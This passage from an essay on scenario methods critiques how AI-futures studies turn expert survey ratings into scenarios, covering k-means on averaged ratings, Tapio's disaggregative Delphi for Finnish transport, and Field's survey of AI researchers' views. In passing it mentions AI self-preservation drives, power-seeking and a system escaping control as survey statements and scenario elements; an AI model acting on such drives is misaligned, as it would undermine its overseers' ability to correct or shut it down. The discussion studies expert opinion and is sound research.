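| Fast transition, strengthened safety governance | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Decentralised diffusion, isolation | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Fast transition, centralised diffusion | 0.82 | 0.42 |

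In the first pair, an AI system becomes superintelligent in days or less, while companies follow common safety standards set by outsiders. In the second, advanced AI is freely available and countries isolate themselves. These two pairs are 0.02 apart, so k-means will almost certainly put them in the same group. The first and third pairs both involve a fast transition, but they are 16 times as far apart, at 0.32.

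The first pair has a middling impact because it averages two extremes. A fast transition had the highest impact of all 46 conditions (0.88), and strengthened safety governance had the lowest (0.12). Averaging them implies that good governance would cancel out much of the danger of a fast transition. One expert might agree, but another might reply that no safety standard helps once a system can redesign itself within hours, and rate the combination close to 0.88.

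Averaging can even create a group that was not in the ratings. If 23 conditions had an impact of 0.2 and the other 23 had an impact of 0.8, then of the 1,035 possible pairs, 253 would average 0.2, 253 would average 0.8, and 529 would average 0.5. An analyst who clustered the pairs would find a large middle group, although no respondent group rated any condition near the middle on average. A scenario based on that group would consist entirely of pairs that combine a mild condition with a severe one.

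### Why Emergence takes place in Asia

The same rule may explain why the scenario Emergence, in which a secret programme suddenly produces a very powerful system, is set in Asia. Respondents rated the three possible regions of origin as follows.

| Region where advanced AI first appears | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| US and Western Europe | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| Asia-Pacific | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Africa or Latin America | 0.53 | 0.27 |

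Emergence also includes AGI, centralised diffusion, a fast transition, the current paradigm, a compute overhang, a timeline of under 20 years, an arms race and power-seeking. Each of these eight conditions has the highest impact in its dimension, and their average impact is 0.79. Asia-Pacific is the closest match among the three regions because it has the highest impact. An exception is system failures, a main danger in Emergence, which have a slightly lower impact (0.68) than misuse (0.71).

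Kilian and colleagues describe Emergence in similar terms, noting that a fast transition, centralised diffusion, a short timeline and leadership by Asian powers all scored above 60 out of 100 for impact. But in describing it they give no reason why a sudden breakthrough should be more likely in Asia than in the West, and they did not ask respondents whether the two were linked.

In the study, "Asia-Pacific" includes Russia and the Middle East, while Japan and Australia count as Western. Respondents may therefore have associated Asia-Pacific with rivals of the United States. Someone who fears that a rival will develop advanced AI first could give the region a high impact rating without expecting AI to develop faster or more secretly there.

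Respondents rated a Western origin as the most likely condition. None of the four scenarios combines it with a fast transition, although one in twelve configurations does (about 1.26 million of the 15 million). A Western government that planned only for the four scenarios might look for a dangerous breakthrough abroad and neglect its own laboratories.

### Averages and joint probabilities

If the likelihood ratings are probabilities, the average of two unequal ratings can't be the probability that both conditions occur, because that probability can't exceed the smaller rating. AGI (0.51) and a competitive transition (0.55) have an average of 0.53, but their joint probability is at most 0.51. It is 0.28 if they are independent and 0.06 if they overlap as little as possible.

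The error grows as a scenario becomes more detailed. Fourteen conditions rated 0.7 each have an average of 0.7, but if they are independent, the probability of all fourteen is 0.7¹⁴, or about 0.007. The nine conditions of Emergence named above have an average likelihood of 0.52. If they were independent, the probability of all nine would be about 0.0024. Many of them probably make one another more likely, so the true probability could be much higher, but it could not exceed 0.38, the likelihood of centralised diffusion.

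Averaging can also make a scenario look more likely when a writer adds details. AGI alone has a rating of 0.51, and adding the hybrid paradigm (0.72) raises the average to 0.62. An analyst who wants a simple score for each pair could use the lower of its two ratings instead. This score would not be a joint probability either, but adding a condition could never raise it.

Kilian and colleagues could reply that they never meant the ratings as strict probabilities. They took their likelihood scale from a risk management toolkit by the MITRE Corporation, an American research organisation, and the ratings add up to more than 1 in all 14 dimensions, not just diffusion. The totals range from 1.36 for international governance to 2.16 for race dynamics, with the three timeline conditions at 1.51.

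Part of the excess for timelines could come from overlapping definitions. The appendix defines the shortest timeline as before 2040 and the middle one as 2035 to 2070, so an expert who expects advanced AI in 2037 could count it under both. The middle period also overlaps with the longest one, which begins about 2062. But for these two short overlaps alone to explain a total of 1.51, respondents would have to place 51 per cent of their probability in them, which seems very unlikely.

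If every respondent rates all three timelines and each person's answers add up to 1, the averages do too, so averaging alone did not cause the excess. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) notes that averaging usually gives an incoherent result when individual answers are incoherent, meaning they break the rules of probability. Geometric pooling avoids this by multiplying the experts' probabilities, taking a root and rescaling the results to add up to 1. An analyst would need the individual answers to use it. It would correct only the totals and would not show whether a short timeline goes together with an arms race.

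If the ratings are only positions on a scale of plausibility, an average of 0.53 means the two conditions are about equally plausible on average. That is a reasonable way to describe the parts of a scenario, but it doesn't measure how plausible the whole scenario is.

Starting with the parts of a scenario is a defensible approach. *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two* proposes that groups first combine their probabilities for "basic" events, then use the results to constrain the probabilities of dependent events. An analyst could treat AGI and a competitive transition as basic events and their combination as a dependent event. The ratings would then limit the joint probability to between 0.06 and 0.51. The analyst would have to ask experts about the combination to narrow that range, but the study's average of 0.53 lies outside it.

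### Opposed camps with the same average

Averages can also hide which conditions the same experts consider likely. In both cases below, the experts split evenly into two camps. Every expert believes that fast growth and an arms race are independent, so each expert's joint probability is the product of their two ratings.

| | Camp 1: fast growth, arms race | Camp 2: fast growth, arms race | Average for each condition | Average joint probability |
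|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same order | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.41 |
| Opposite order | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.09 |

In the first case, members of one camp give the combination of fast growth and an arms race a chance of 0.81 and members of the other give it 0.01, for an average of 0.41. In the second case, everyone gives it 0.09. In both cases, the panel's average is 0.5 for fast growth and 0.5 for an arms race. An analyst who had only those averages and assumed the two were independent would calculate 0.25, which is wrong in both cases.

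The first case also shows that a panel's pooled opinion can contain a link that no member believes in. The pooled probability of an arms race is 0.5, but given fast growth it rises to 0.41 / 0.5, or 0.82, because fast growth would be evidence that the first camp understands the world better, and that camp also expects an arms race. Dietrich and List (2014) give a climate example in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*. Even if every expert on a panel thinks that high greenhouse gas concentrations and ice-free Arctic summers are unrelated, the two will generally be related in the panel's average. Dietrich and List doubt that pooling must always preserve such independence, since experts may have no causal reason for believing in it. In scenario building, though, the link would mislead anyone who took it as an expert judgement that fast growth leads to an arms race.

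Joint answers can also help an analyst judge the experts. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) gives the example of a man who wants to know whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California. He asks two professors a combined question about where Nixon lives and whether Nixon is an extraterrestrial. Their answers give him reason to trust one professor completely and ignore the other, which he could not have learned from their answers about the two states alone. Similarly, a respondent who rates low capability and a fast transition as very likely to occur together has probably misread the definitions, and an analyst would not notice this from separate ratings.

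The study's four scenarios contain no information about which conditions the same person considered likely, because the procedure uses only average ratings. Randomly shuffling the likelihood ratings for a fast transition among the people who answered that question, and doing the same for every other condition and for impact, would leave the averages unchanged. The pairs would have the same coordinates, and k-means would produce the same groups from the same starting points.

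In the study, respondents with only basic knowledge of AI safety gave widely scattered ratings, while those with more expertise stayed closer to the middle. The published averages therefore combine the answers of people who used the scale quite differently, though this does not prove that there were opposed camps.

Dietrich and List point out that averaging each question separately lets a panel divide a complicated problem into simple ones, and that nobody can then change the panel's answer about snow by adding a question about hail. Clustering removes the second advantage. If a team adds a condition to the questionnaire, the new pairs can shift the cluster centres, and old pairs may move to another group even though nobody has changed their mind about them.

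### Groups in data without groups

K-means always returns the number of groups the analyst requests, even if the data contain no distinct groups. The six answers from 0 to 50 are evenly spaced, so there is no natural place to divide them. Yet two groups explain 77 per cent of their variance and three explain 91 per cent. A reader might mistake these high figures for evidence of two or three schools of thought.

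Sorting ratings into groups reduces variance even when the data contain no real groups. If answers to one question are spread evenly, two groups leave about a quarter of the variance within the groups, three leave a ninth and four leave a sixteenth. If impact and likelihood ratings are spread evenly over a square, four groups leave a quarter, so four groups could explain 75 per cent of the variance in data with no pattern. Kilian and colleagues do not report the figure for their own groups, but anything close to 75 per cent would be weak evidence that four distinct kinds of future exist.

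Many analysts choose the number of groups with an elbow plot, which graphs the total squared distance of data points from their group centres against the number of groups. They look for the bend in the curve, after which adding groups brings little improvement. Schubert drew these plots for several artificial data sets, and the plots for evenly spread data and for a single bell-shaped cloud looked much like the plot for three separate groups.

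Another common measure, the silhouette, compares how close each item is to its own group and to the nearest other group. A value near 1 indicates clear separation, and a value near 0 hardly any. Schubert used it to choose the number of groups in evenly spread data and got four. A team could therefore follow a recognised procedure and arrive at four scenarios from data that contain no groups.

In *Drawing Lines in Psychological Space*, Pinto, Marques and Lopez (2026) tested k-means on artificial data sets resembling psychological questionnaires, each with 2,000 observations and six variables. They also measured how well the groups from different random starts agreed, where 1 means identical groups. Three of the data sets had no real groups.

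| Artificial data | Groups chosen | Silhouette | Agreement between starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random values | 10 | about 0.13 | 0.33 |
| One bell-shaped cloud, variables unrelated | 7 | about 0.12 | 0.34 |
| One bell-shaped cloud, variables correlated | 2 | about 0.26 | 1.00 |

In the first two sets, the groups changed considerably with the starting points, which might have warned an analyst that they weren't real. In the third, every start produced the same two groups because k-means cut one long cloud of points in half. For comparison, a data set with five real groups had a silhouette of about 0.82. The average profiles of the false groups looked convincing even in the random data, so an analyst could easily have named the groups and written a story about each.

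The third data set is the most relevant to AI scenarios. Correlated ratings are common in surveys, for example when some people rate every danger as severe and others rate every danger as mild. The pairs in the study also form an elongated cloud, because impact varies more than likelihood. A division into high and low impact might therefore be perfectly reproducible even if there are not two separate kinds of future.

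### Exploration instead of prediction

Kilian and colleagues anticipated some of these objections, stating that they aimed to outline the range of plausible futures rather than predict a particular path for AI. In the recruitment post, *AI Alternative Futures*, participants were likewise asked to help explore what could happen, not what will. This is a good answer to the demand for an exact probability for each scenario.

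However, the study makes claims about likelihood. It calls Emergence "somewhat unlikely" and reports that participants ranked Shadow Intelligent Networks between somewhat and very likely. It also reports that experts expected advanced AI to arrive in 20 to 40 years "in this scenario". But respondents had not rated the finished scenarios and had given only a general opinion on timelines.

Grouping by similar ratings also makes it harder to get the variety that exploration requires. The team describes its four scenarios as running from the lowest impact to the highest. Futures that mix very dangerous and very safe conditions end up in the middle, where they are hard to distinguish from futures made of moderate conditions. These mixed futures could be especially interesting to a planner. For example, an arms race in which companies still agree on strict safety standards would raise the question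 of whether those standards could survive pressure from governments.

### Was interdependence assessed separately?

The team's second reply was to participants who objected that the dimensions depended on one another. The team told them to judge each condition independently because it would evaluate the interdependencies in a separate step. It did so by correlating the ratings and searching the resulting network for communities, without asking the experts any more questions.

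The published averages cast doubt on that step. The two communities contain 33 of the 46 conditions, plus three superintelligence conditions for which the study gives no averages. All 16 conditions in the first community have a higher impact than likelihood, and all 17 in the second have a higher likelihood than impact. Randomly dividing the 33 conditions into groups of 16 and 17 would produce this exact split less than one time in a billion.

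Conditions with nearly the same impact are in different communities, so the first community is not simply a group of the dangerous conditions, even though experts could reasonably expect those to occur together.

| Condition | Impact | Likelihood | Community |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual developer | 0.56 | 0.31 | First |
| Multipolar diffusion | 0.56 | 0.66 | Second |
| Origin in Africa or Latin America | 0.53 | 0.27 | First |
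| Moderate capability | 0.47 | 0.62 | Second |

An individual developer and an origin in Africa or Latin America have no obvious connection with an arms race or weak governance, but they are in the same community. Respondents rated all of them higher for impact than for likelihood.

This probably happened because the team put each condition's impact and likelihood ratings into a single column before calculating the correlations. The network used both kinds of raw score, but the study does not explain how the team combined them. A fast transition averages 0.45 for likelihood and 0.88 for impact, and Asia-Pacific averages 0.54 and 0.66. Both rise, so if each column held only these two averages, their correlation would be exactly 1. A Western origin falls from 0.78 to 0.20, so its correlation with each of them would be exactly −1. Using individual ratings would make the correlations less extreme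 but could leave the same division.

If this explanation is right, the network provides no independent evidence that a fast transition belongs with an Asian origin. The team would have to repeat the analysis using only the likelihood ratings and counting each respondent as one data point.

### Checks on clusters of ratings

Analysts should test whether the data contain groups before clustering them. *An Effective and Efficient Approach for Clusterability Evaluation* (2016) recommends making this a separate first step and considering other methods if the test finds too little structure. For the National Intelligence University study, it would make sense to test the 46 conditions before combining them into pairs, because the pairs all come from the same 92 averages, even though they make the data set look much larger.

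If the test does find groups, analysts can try different numbers of them. Kilian and colleagues could have published the results for three, five and six groups next to those for four. If a fast transition, an arms race and power-seeking fall in the same group each time, the core of the Emergence scenario does not depend on the choice of four. If the arms race moves to another group when the number changes, readers should know that before they plan for the scenario. The elbow plot and the silhouette can help analysts choose the number, but analysts should not rely on them alone.

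Repeating the procedure from many random starts takes almost no effort and can reveal an unstable result. The team could report how often each pair grouped together in the published version ended up together again. But the correlated data of Pinto and colleagues show why even perfect agreement isn't enough.

A better test is therefore to compare the real data with data that have no groups. *An unsupervised learning approach to evaluate questionnaire data* (2023) describes the gap statistic, which compares how compact the groups are in the real data with how compact they would be in this reference data. Analysts often create the reference data by drawing random points evenly from the range of the real data. In Schubert's tests, the gap statistic correctly found a single group in bell-shaped data, but its result for evenly spread data changed with the random numbers used.

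For pairs of conditions, the reference data would need the same averaging as the real ratings. Averages of two random numbers tend to fall near the middle, so comparing the real pairs with evenly spread points could make a pattern produced only by the averaging look like real structure. The team could instead shuffle the 46 likelihood averages among the conditions, form new pairs and run k-means again, repeating this a thousand times. If the real groups were no more compact than most of the shuffled ones, the particular combinations of impact and likelihood would not support four scenarios.

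Analysts should also avoid using an ordinary significance test to confirm that the groups differ. K-means places the centres where they divide the data well, so the groups would differ even in random data. Pinto and colleagues cite research by Chen and Witten showing that such tests produce too many false positives when analysts use the same data to form the groups and test them. A new sample of respondents would provide a fairer test.

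Publishing each respondent's answers, with identifying details removed, would be the most useful improvement. Readers could then see how many people considered both a fast transition and an Asian origin likely, look for groups with opposing views, and recalculate the averages using only the experts' ratings. They could also see how many people rated all three timelines and whether any of those people's three ratings added up to 1.

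## Experts describe their own futures and are grouped by similarity

Analysts can keep each expert's answers together by having experts describe whole futures and then grouping similar ones. The Finnish researcher Petri Tapio showed how to do this in *Disaggregative policy Delphi* (2003), a study of road transport. In his method, the disaggregative Delphi, analysts identify distinct views of the future and turn each into a scenario, rather than seeking consensus as in a traditional Delphi survey.

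Tapio wanted to limit the researcher's influence on the choice of scenarios. He argued that, in the worst case, a researcher builds them from personal views and oversimplifies what the panel said. His solution was to have a computer group the panel's answers before anyone wrote the scenarios.

### Three curves to 2025

The panellists represented interest groups in the transport sector. Tapio showed them how gross domestic product (GDP), road traffic volume, and carbon dioxide emissions from road traffic had changed in Finland between 1970 and 1996. The panellists then continued the curves to 2025, once for the future their organisation thought probable and once for the future it preferred. They also explained why things would develop that way and which policies would bring it about. The first round used a fairly open questionnaire and the second a fairly structured interview.

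The panellists could draw any curve they liked, but Tapio had chosen the three quantities. A panellist who expected railways to replace cars could draw the effect on road traffic but had to describe the rest in words.

Many Delphi studies give the panel much less freedom. *Lessons Learned from a Two-Round Delphi-based Scenario Study* (Schmalz, Spinler and Ringbeck, 2021) describes a survey on air travel in 2035. The researchers drafted 51 statements about the future from the literature and 18 interviews, then cut the list to 17. Panellists rated each statement for probability, impact and desirability. This format kept the questionnaire short, but panellists who thought a statement improbable could only use an optional comment to say what they expected instead.

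### From 24 responses to six groups

Tapio compared responses using Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between two responses. Two people who drew nearly the same three curves are therefore close together, while a large difference on just one curve can put two people far apart.

He then sorted the responses by complete linkage (the furthest-neighbour method). The computer starts with each response in its own group and repeatedly joins the two closest groups. It measures the distance between two groups by the two responses, one from each group, that are furthest apart, so it adds a response to a group only if the response is reasonably close to every response already in it.

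Suppose five experts predict when AI will be able to do most research work, and their answers are 2030, 2032, 2037, 2045 and 2048. The computer joins them in four steps.

| Step | Groups joined | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2030 and 2032 | 2 years |
| 2 | 2045 and 2048 | 3 years |
| 3 | 2030–2032 and 2037 | 7 years |
| 4 | 2030–2037 and 2045–2048 | 18 years |

The analyst decides where to stop. Stopping before the last step leaves an early group and a late group, and the jump from 7 to 18 years is a good reason to stop there. An analyst who doubts that 2037 belongs with 2030 can stop one step sooner and keep three groups. Unlike k-means, the method needs no random starting positions, and the analyst can look at every number of groups before choosing one. However, the computer never undoes a step, so a bad early join affects all the later ones.

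Tapio sorted 24 responses this way and kept six groups. He used each group's average as the numbers for a scenario and attached the arguments that the group's members had given for their curves.

### Why the curves belong together

In the study by Kilian and colleagues, an analyst could shuffle the ratings for one condition among the respondents without changing any of the four scenarios. Shuffling the emissions curves among Tapio's panellists would change the distances between responses, and probably the groups too. For example, a panellist who had drawn low traffic and low emissions might end up with low traffic and high emissions.

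This matters most for relationships between variables. In the invented example below, GDP and road traffic are both 100 today, and two panellists draw the values of both variables for 2025.

| | GDP | Traffic | Traffic per unit of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panellist A | 200 | 100 | 0.5 |
| Panellist B | 100 | 200 | 2 |
| Average curves | 150 | 150 | 1 |

Panellist A expects the economy to need half as much traffic for each unit of output, and B expects it to need twice as much. An analyst who averages their GDP curves and then their traffic curves gets a future in which this relationship doesn't change, which neither panellist expects. Grouping avoids this mistake only if A and B end up in different groups, because the forecasts within each group are still averaged.

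In *Climate and traffic*, Tapio (2002) interpreted his six groups through relationships of this kind. He looked for "immaterialisation" (broadly, the economy needs less traffic) and "dematerialisation" (broadly, the economy causes less pollution for what it produces). Finland had seen no immaterialisation and only a little dematerialisation between 1970 and 1996, but all six groups anticipated dematerialisation by 2025, and five also anticipated immaterialisation.

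The panel's futures differed from one another, but nearly all departed from the past in the same optimistic direction. Some of that optimism may come from the preferable futures, in which panellists drew what their organisations wanted. A computer can group only the futures that someone has drawn, so a government that wanted to prepare for another thirty years of the old pattern would have had to write that scenario itself.

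### The choice of six groups

Tapio's data allowed three, four, six or ten groups. Ten groups would have contained fewer than three responses each on average, but using fewer groups combines people who disagree.

With four groups, for example, the third and fourth of Tapio's six groups merge. In the units of his published table, members of the third group put GDP at 13.0 to 14.1 and members of the fourth put it at 18.0 to 21.6. The merged group's average, recalculated here from his figures, is 17.1, but none of its members drew a GDP between 14.1 and 18.0. A scenario with a GDP of 17.1 would look like a moderate view of Finland's economy, although it combines panellists who expected less growth with others who expected more.

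Tapio acknowledges that cluster analysis can't determine the number of scenarios and the researcher has to choose, but he says the analysis at least makes the choice well argued. That is a fair defence when the researcher publishes the individual responses, because readers can then see which people would be combined if there were fewer groups. The defence is weaker if the groups are meant to describe the panel, because complete linkage, like k-means, divides answers into groups even when they are evenly spread. Six groups therefore don't prove that there were six schools of thought.

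### The units decide who is similar

The groups also depend on how the analyst scales each variable. Tapio did not standardise his three variables, so traffic, which varied most in absolute terms, had the greatest influence on the distances. Two panellists with similar traffic curves could count as close even if they disagreed about the economy.

His published group averages show how much this can matter. The distances below are newly calculated from them. In the second row, each variable is first divided by its 1996 value, so that a doubling of GDP counts as much as a doubling of traffic.

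| Distance from the centre of the third group | To the second group | To the fourth group |
|---|---|---|
| Original units | 14.0 | 7.1 |
| Relative to 1996 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The third group is much closer to the fourth than to the second in the original units, but closer to the second when values are expressed relative to 1996. An analyst who used relative values might therefore have merged the second and third groups before the third and fourth. This comparison covers only the group averages, so the whole analysis would have to be rerun to find out whether any of the 24 responses would change groups.

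Neither set of units is correct in itself. A ministry of finance might want differences in GDP to count most, while a climate agency might prioritise differences in emissions. The analyst should decide deliberately which differences count most, because otherwise the weighting can depend on whether a table gives traffic in millions or billions of kilometres.

*Towards sustainable mobility* (Kiviluoto, Tapio and colleagues, 2022), a later Finnish study of walking and cycling, did rescale the answers. Panellists drew curves for five modes of transport, and the much longer distances by car would otherwise have outweighed the rest. In Helsinki in 2018, people travelled an average of 11.7 kilometres a day by car and walked 1.2, so without rescaling, a doubling of walking would have counted about as much as a 10 per cent change in driving.

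The team set the highest answer for each mode in 2034 to 100 and expressed all other answers relative to it. This gives walking and driving similar weight, but it also gives one extreme panellist a lot of influence. Suppose three people expect 10, 12 and 14 kilometres of cycling a week and a fourth expects 40. The first three become 25, 30 and 35, a range of 10 points. Without the fourth person, they would be 71, 86 and 100, a range of 29 points, and their cycling answers would affect the grouping far more. Analysts can check for this by repeating the analysis without the extreme answer.

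### Similar curves for different reasons

In Tapio's second-round interviews, some panellists who had drawn similar futures had quite different theories of how those futures would come about, a problem that could not be seen in the numbers. One member of the second group, for instance, gave different reasons from the rest.

Experts who describe similar futures may expect them for different reasons. This has little effect on a description of 2025, but it matters a great deal for a pathway. For example, two panellists might both describe flat traffic and falling emissions, one because high fuel taxes discourage driving and the other because people work from home. A scenario that combines their arguments might begin with a tax that the second panellist considers unnecessary. If the government then decides against the tax, the first panellist's future becomes less likely, while the second's is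 unaffected.

Another difficulty is that two of the six groups have only one or two members. A Delphi survey that aimed for consensus might have treated these people as outliers and asked them to justify their views, whereas Tapio turned each group's views into a scenario. This is useful for finding futures that most experts overlook. But each of these two scenarios then depends on the arguments of one or two people, and all six may look equally well supported when presented side by side. A simple remedy is to print the number of responses next to each scenario.

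In *The unholy marriage?*, Tapio, Paloniemi and colleagues (2011) reviewed seven disaggregative Delphi studies carried out in Finland between 1999 and 2008 to see how well researchers had combined numbers and arguments. Only one study fully integrated the two. In the other six, either the numbers or the arguments dominated, although the other still contributed useful points. Their advice included planning for gaps in the data and checking each finished scenario for consistency.

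Two years later, Varho and Tapio (2013) proposed a more systematic procedure in *Combining the qualitative and quantitative with the Q2 scenario technique* and applied it to Finnish transport up to 2050. The Q2 technique uses a Delphi survey of experts, whose numerical answers the researchers group by cluster analysis. The researchers also sort the content of interviews into themes. They then combine both kinds of material in a futures table, which lists the important features of the future and the forms each could take, and build the scenarios from this table.

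The table makes the interviews harder to neglect because it puts arguments about housing or taxation next to the traffic figures. But it carries a similar risk to the tables used in morphological analysis. If the researchers record that one person expected denser cities and another expected road pricing, but not who said what, they may combine the two in a scenario that neither person described. They can prevent this by labeling each entry with the responses it came from.

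### Five scenarios for walking and cycling

Kiviluoto and colleagues used the newer procedure in their study of walking and cycling. They listed 69 possible participants by expertise, employer, age and other characteristics to make sure no important perspective was missing, and 30 took part. Over 14 days in April 2020, the participants continued curves for walking, cycling, buses, rail and private cars from 2016 to 2034. Like Tapio's panellists, they drew a probable future and a desirable one.

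The team treated each person's two futures as separate cases, so one person could belong to two groups. Thirty people could have supplied 60 cases, but only 32 cases included answers for all five modes, so nearly half of the possible cases were left out of the grouping. This may have favoured the views of people with enough patience or confidence to complete every curve.

The team again used complete linkage. It compared the results for two to ten groups and chose five because they were distinct, fairly uniform and relevant to policy. It then sorted the written comments by group and coded them under seven headings, such as urban structure and decision-making. The group averages supplied the traffic figures for the scenarios:

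- **Business as Usual Plus:** Walking and cycling grow slightly, but towns remain dependent on cars.
- **The Demise of Bus Transport:** Rail travel grows strongly while people abandon buses.
- **The Era of Soft Modes:** Walking and cycling increase considerably and driving falls.
- **Public Transport Serving All:** Buses and trains replace many car journeys.
- **Car-dependent Lifestyles Persist:** Driving stays at about the same level, and walking declines slightly.

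Sorting comments by group gives each story a clear origin, which the scenarios of the Centre for Future Generations lack. In one case, however, the team could not match the numbers with comments about the same future. The fourth group contained only desirable futures, drawn by four respondents who had written little about them. The team instead used their comments about the probable future, reasoning that these also contained some idea of what was desirable. The resulting scenario combines the figures these people hoped for with explanations of what they expected, although what a person says about each can differ greatly.

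A group that mixes probable and desirable futures creates a similar ambiguity. One person may fear a future that another hopes for, but the computer will group them together if their curves match. Readers can interpret such a scenario only if the researchers report how many members considered it probable. Kiviluoto and colleagues mark each case in their tree diagram as desirable or probable, which provides this information.

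The team also drew a "transition pathway" for each scenario, showing which factors support it and which hinder it. These diagrams show causes but not the order of events. To find a sequence, Järvi, Tuominen and colleagues went further in *A transport policy tool for reduction of CO2 emissions in Finland*. They turned Delphi answers into visions of the future and then used backcasting, in which planners start from a future they want and work backwards to the policies that could lead to it. For a catastrophe, the same exercise would start from the harm and work backwards to the decisions that allowed it.

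### A real response in place of the average

Analysts could avoid some of these distortions by building each scenario on its group's medoid, the response with the smallest total distance to the others in the group. In the example of the five experts, the early group gave the years 2030, 2032 and 2037. Their average is 2033, which nobody named. The medoid is 2032, because its distances to the other two answers add up to 7 years, compared with 9 for 2030 and 12 for 2037.

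The difference between a group's average and its central response is small with a single variable but can be large with several. Suppose two experts expect one company to dominate AI and a third expects seven companies of equal strength. All three are in the same group because they agree about everything else. Their average is three companies, a kind of rivalry that none of them foresees. The central response will contain either one company or seven, along with the governance and pace of progress that the same expert considered compatible with that number. It also comes with one person's reasons, so the writer doesn't have to reconcile conflicting explanations.

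If an analyst merged the third and fourth groups of the transport study, the central response would have a GDP of either at most 14.1 or at least 18.0. The scenario would therefore represent one side of the merged group and leave out the other. The analyst should also publish the range of answers, and reconsider the merger if that range contains a wide gap.

In a group of two, both responses are equally central, so the analyst has to pick one. A real response may also contain an odd detail that nobody else in the group would accept, or allow colleagues to recognise an anonymous participant. The analyst can ask the participant for permission to use the response, then show it to other members of the group and ask which parts they disagree with.

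### Delphi surveys about AI

Researchers have run many Delphi surveys on AI, often to find agreement among experts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the method as "structured expert consensus" and cites a review of 13 Delphi studies on the future of AI, conducted between 2014 and 2024. The studies covered health care, manufacturing and the general development of AI capabilities.

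*Governing rapid technological change* (2025) is a recent exception. It reports a two-round Policy Delphi, a form of the Delphi method that explores opposing positions, with 29 European experts on AI policy in mid-2024. The first round was meant to identify the issues that divided the experts most, such as gaps in EU regulation, citizen participation and the need for an industrial policy. The researchers searched the answers for themes and opposing perspectives, and recorded scores, levels of consensus and comments for each question.

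That is a good way to find out where a panel disagrees. To build scenarios, the researchers would also have to rearrange the answers by person and check, for example, whether those who wanted an industrial policy for Europe also expected global cooperation to fail.

### Two viewpoints on AI risk

Severin Field's survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, published in February 2025, reports that AI experts "cluster into two viewpoints", one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. This appears to supply the missing step. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 responded. The answers almost certainly date from 2024.

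Participants rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5. Field had taken the statements from 42 earlier interviews with AI researchers, using the language model Claude to extract the main objections to AI safety work. Five of the statements define the two viewpoints.

| Statement | Viewpoint | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | Tool | 37% |
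| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | Tool | 43% |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | Tool | 35% |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | Agent | 51% |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | Agent | 77% |

To find the viewpoints, Field calculated the correlation between answers to each pair of statements. He then drew a network linking two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25 and statistically significant. The tool beliefs formed one cluster and the agent beliefs another. Unlike Tapio, who grouped responses, Field grouped beliefs. He does not report dividing the 111 people into two camps.

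The correlations do preserve some information about individuals, since they show that people who agreed with one tool belief were more likely to agree with another. But a correlation of 0.25 is weak. Suppose half the respondents agree with each of three statements and half disagree, and every pair of statements has a correlation of 0.25. About 62 per cent of people will then give matching answers to any two of the statements, compared with 50 per cent by chance, and only 44 per cent will give the same answer to all three. Some of the links in the network are stronger than this, but the threshold is low enough that most experts could fit neither viewpoint.

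In the published results, 43 per cent of experts think catastrophic risks are overstated and 77 per cent think researchers should be concerned about them. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20 per cent must hold both views. The two views are compatible, since an expert may think that newspapers exaggerate the danger and still want her colleagues to study it.

Field associates the agent viewpoint with safety researchers, but very few took part. The reported shares of each profession are consistent with a total of 86 people, including 8 safety researchers, but not with a total of 111. The safety researchers' nine average ratings are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered these questions. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge.

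A group as small as the seven safety researchers can still affect the correlations if its views are extreme. They rejected the claims that risks are overstated (an average rating of 1.57, compared with 3.13 for all respondents) and that people can always turn AI off (1.29, compared with 2.76). Even if the two beliefs were unrelated among everyone else, these seven people would produce a correlation of about 0.13 between the beliefs. Part of the link may therefore reflect the difference between safety researchers and other professions. Recalculating the network without the safety researchers would show how much of the link remains.

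Field also tested whether reading a short text could change participants' viewpoints. Each participant read one of four texts, ranging from a warning about superhuman AI to an ordinary news article, then rated the statements again. Their answers hardly changed, which he took as evidence of coherent worldviews. But only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 per text, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. A few minutes of reading is also a weaker test than several rounds of a Delphi survey.

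An analyst could test whether there are two camps by treating each person's nine ratings as one response and grouping people with similar responses, as Tapio did. The ratings all use the same scale, which removes the worst problem with units. The study's claim would be much stronger if most experts formed two compact groups, but if many fell in between, it would be more accurate to say that experts differ by degrees.

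### From a viewpoint to a scenario

Even if the experts formed two clearly separate camps, these would not yet be two scenarios, because the statements contain no dates, actors or events. They describe only what kind of thing AI is and how seriously people should take its risks. The survey did ask when people should build AGI, with answers from "never" to "as fast as possible", but the answers are preferences, and an expert who wants a long delay may still expect none.

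People with the same viewpoint can also expect very different futures. Someone who sees AI as a controllable tool might expect it to bring general prosperity or to help a dictator control a population. Some participants described dangers that could arise without an uncontrollable agent. One was more worried about "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Another listed slow harm to society from fake news, growing inequality and autonomous weapons that lead to more military confrontation. A scenario writer who treated the tool viewpoint as the optimistic one would miss these dangers.

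A disaggregative Delphi on AI could fill the gap by asking experts to describe futures themselves. The organisers might show them curves of past changes in the computing power of the largest AI systems, the number of leading developers and the number of countries with binding rules. Each expert would extend the three curves to 2035, for a probable and a preferable future, and explain what drives them. Experts would also describe the most serious harm they expect over that period, since it is hard to judge risk from the curves alone.

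Field's statements would be useful at this stage. Two experts might both predict rapid growth, the same handful of developers and weak rules, while one expects criminals to misuse an obedient system and the other expects the system to escape control. The computer would group them together because their curves match. Their answers about tools and agents would give the analyst a reason to split the group and write two pathways, because a switch that reliably turns AI off could prevent a catastrophe caused by loss of control but do little about criminal misuse.

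## Experts judge how developments affect one another

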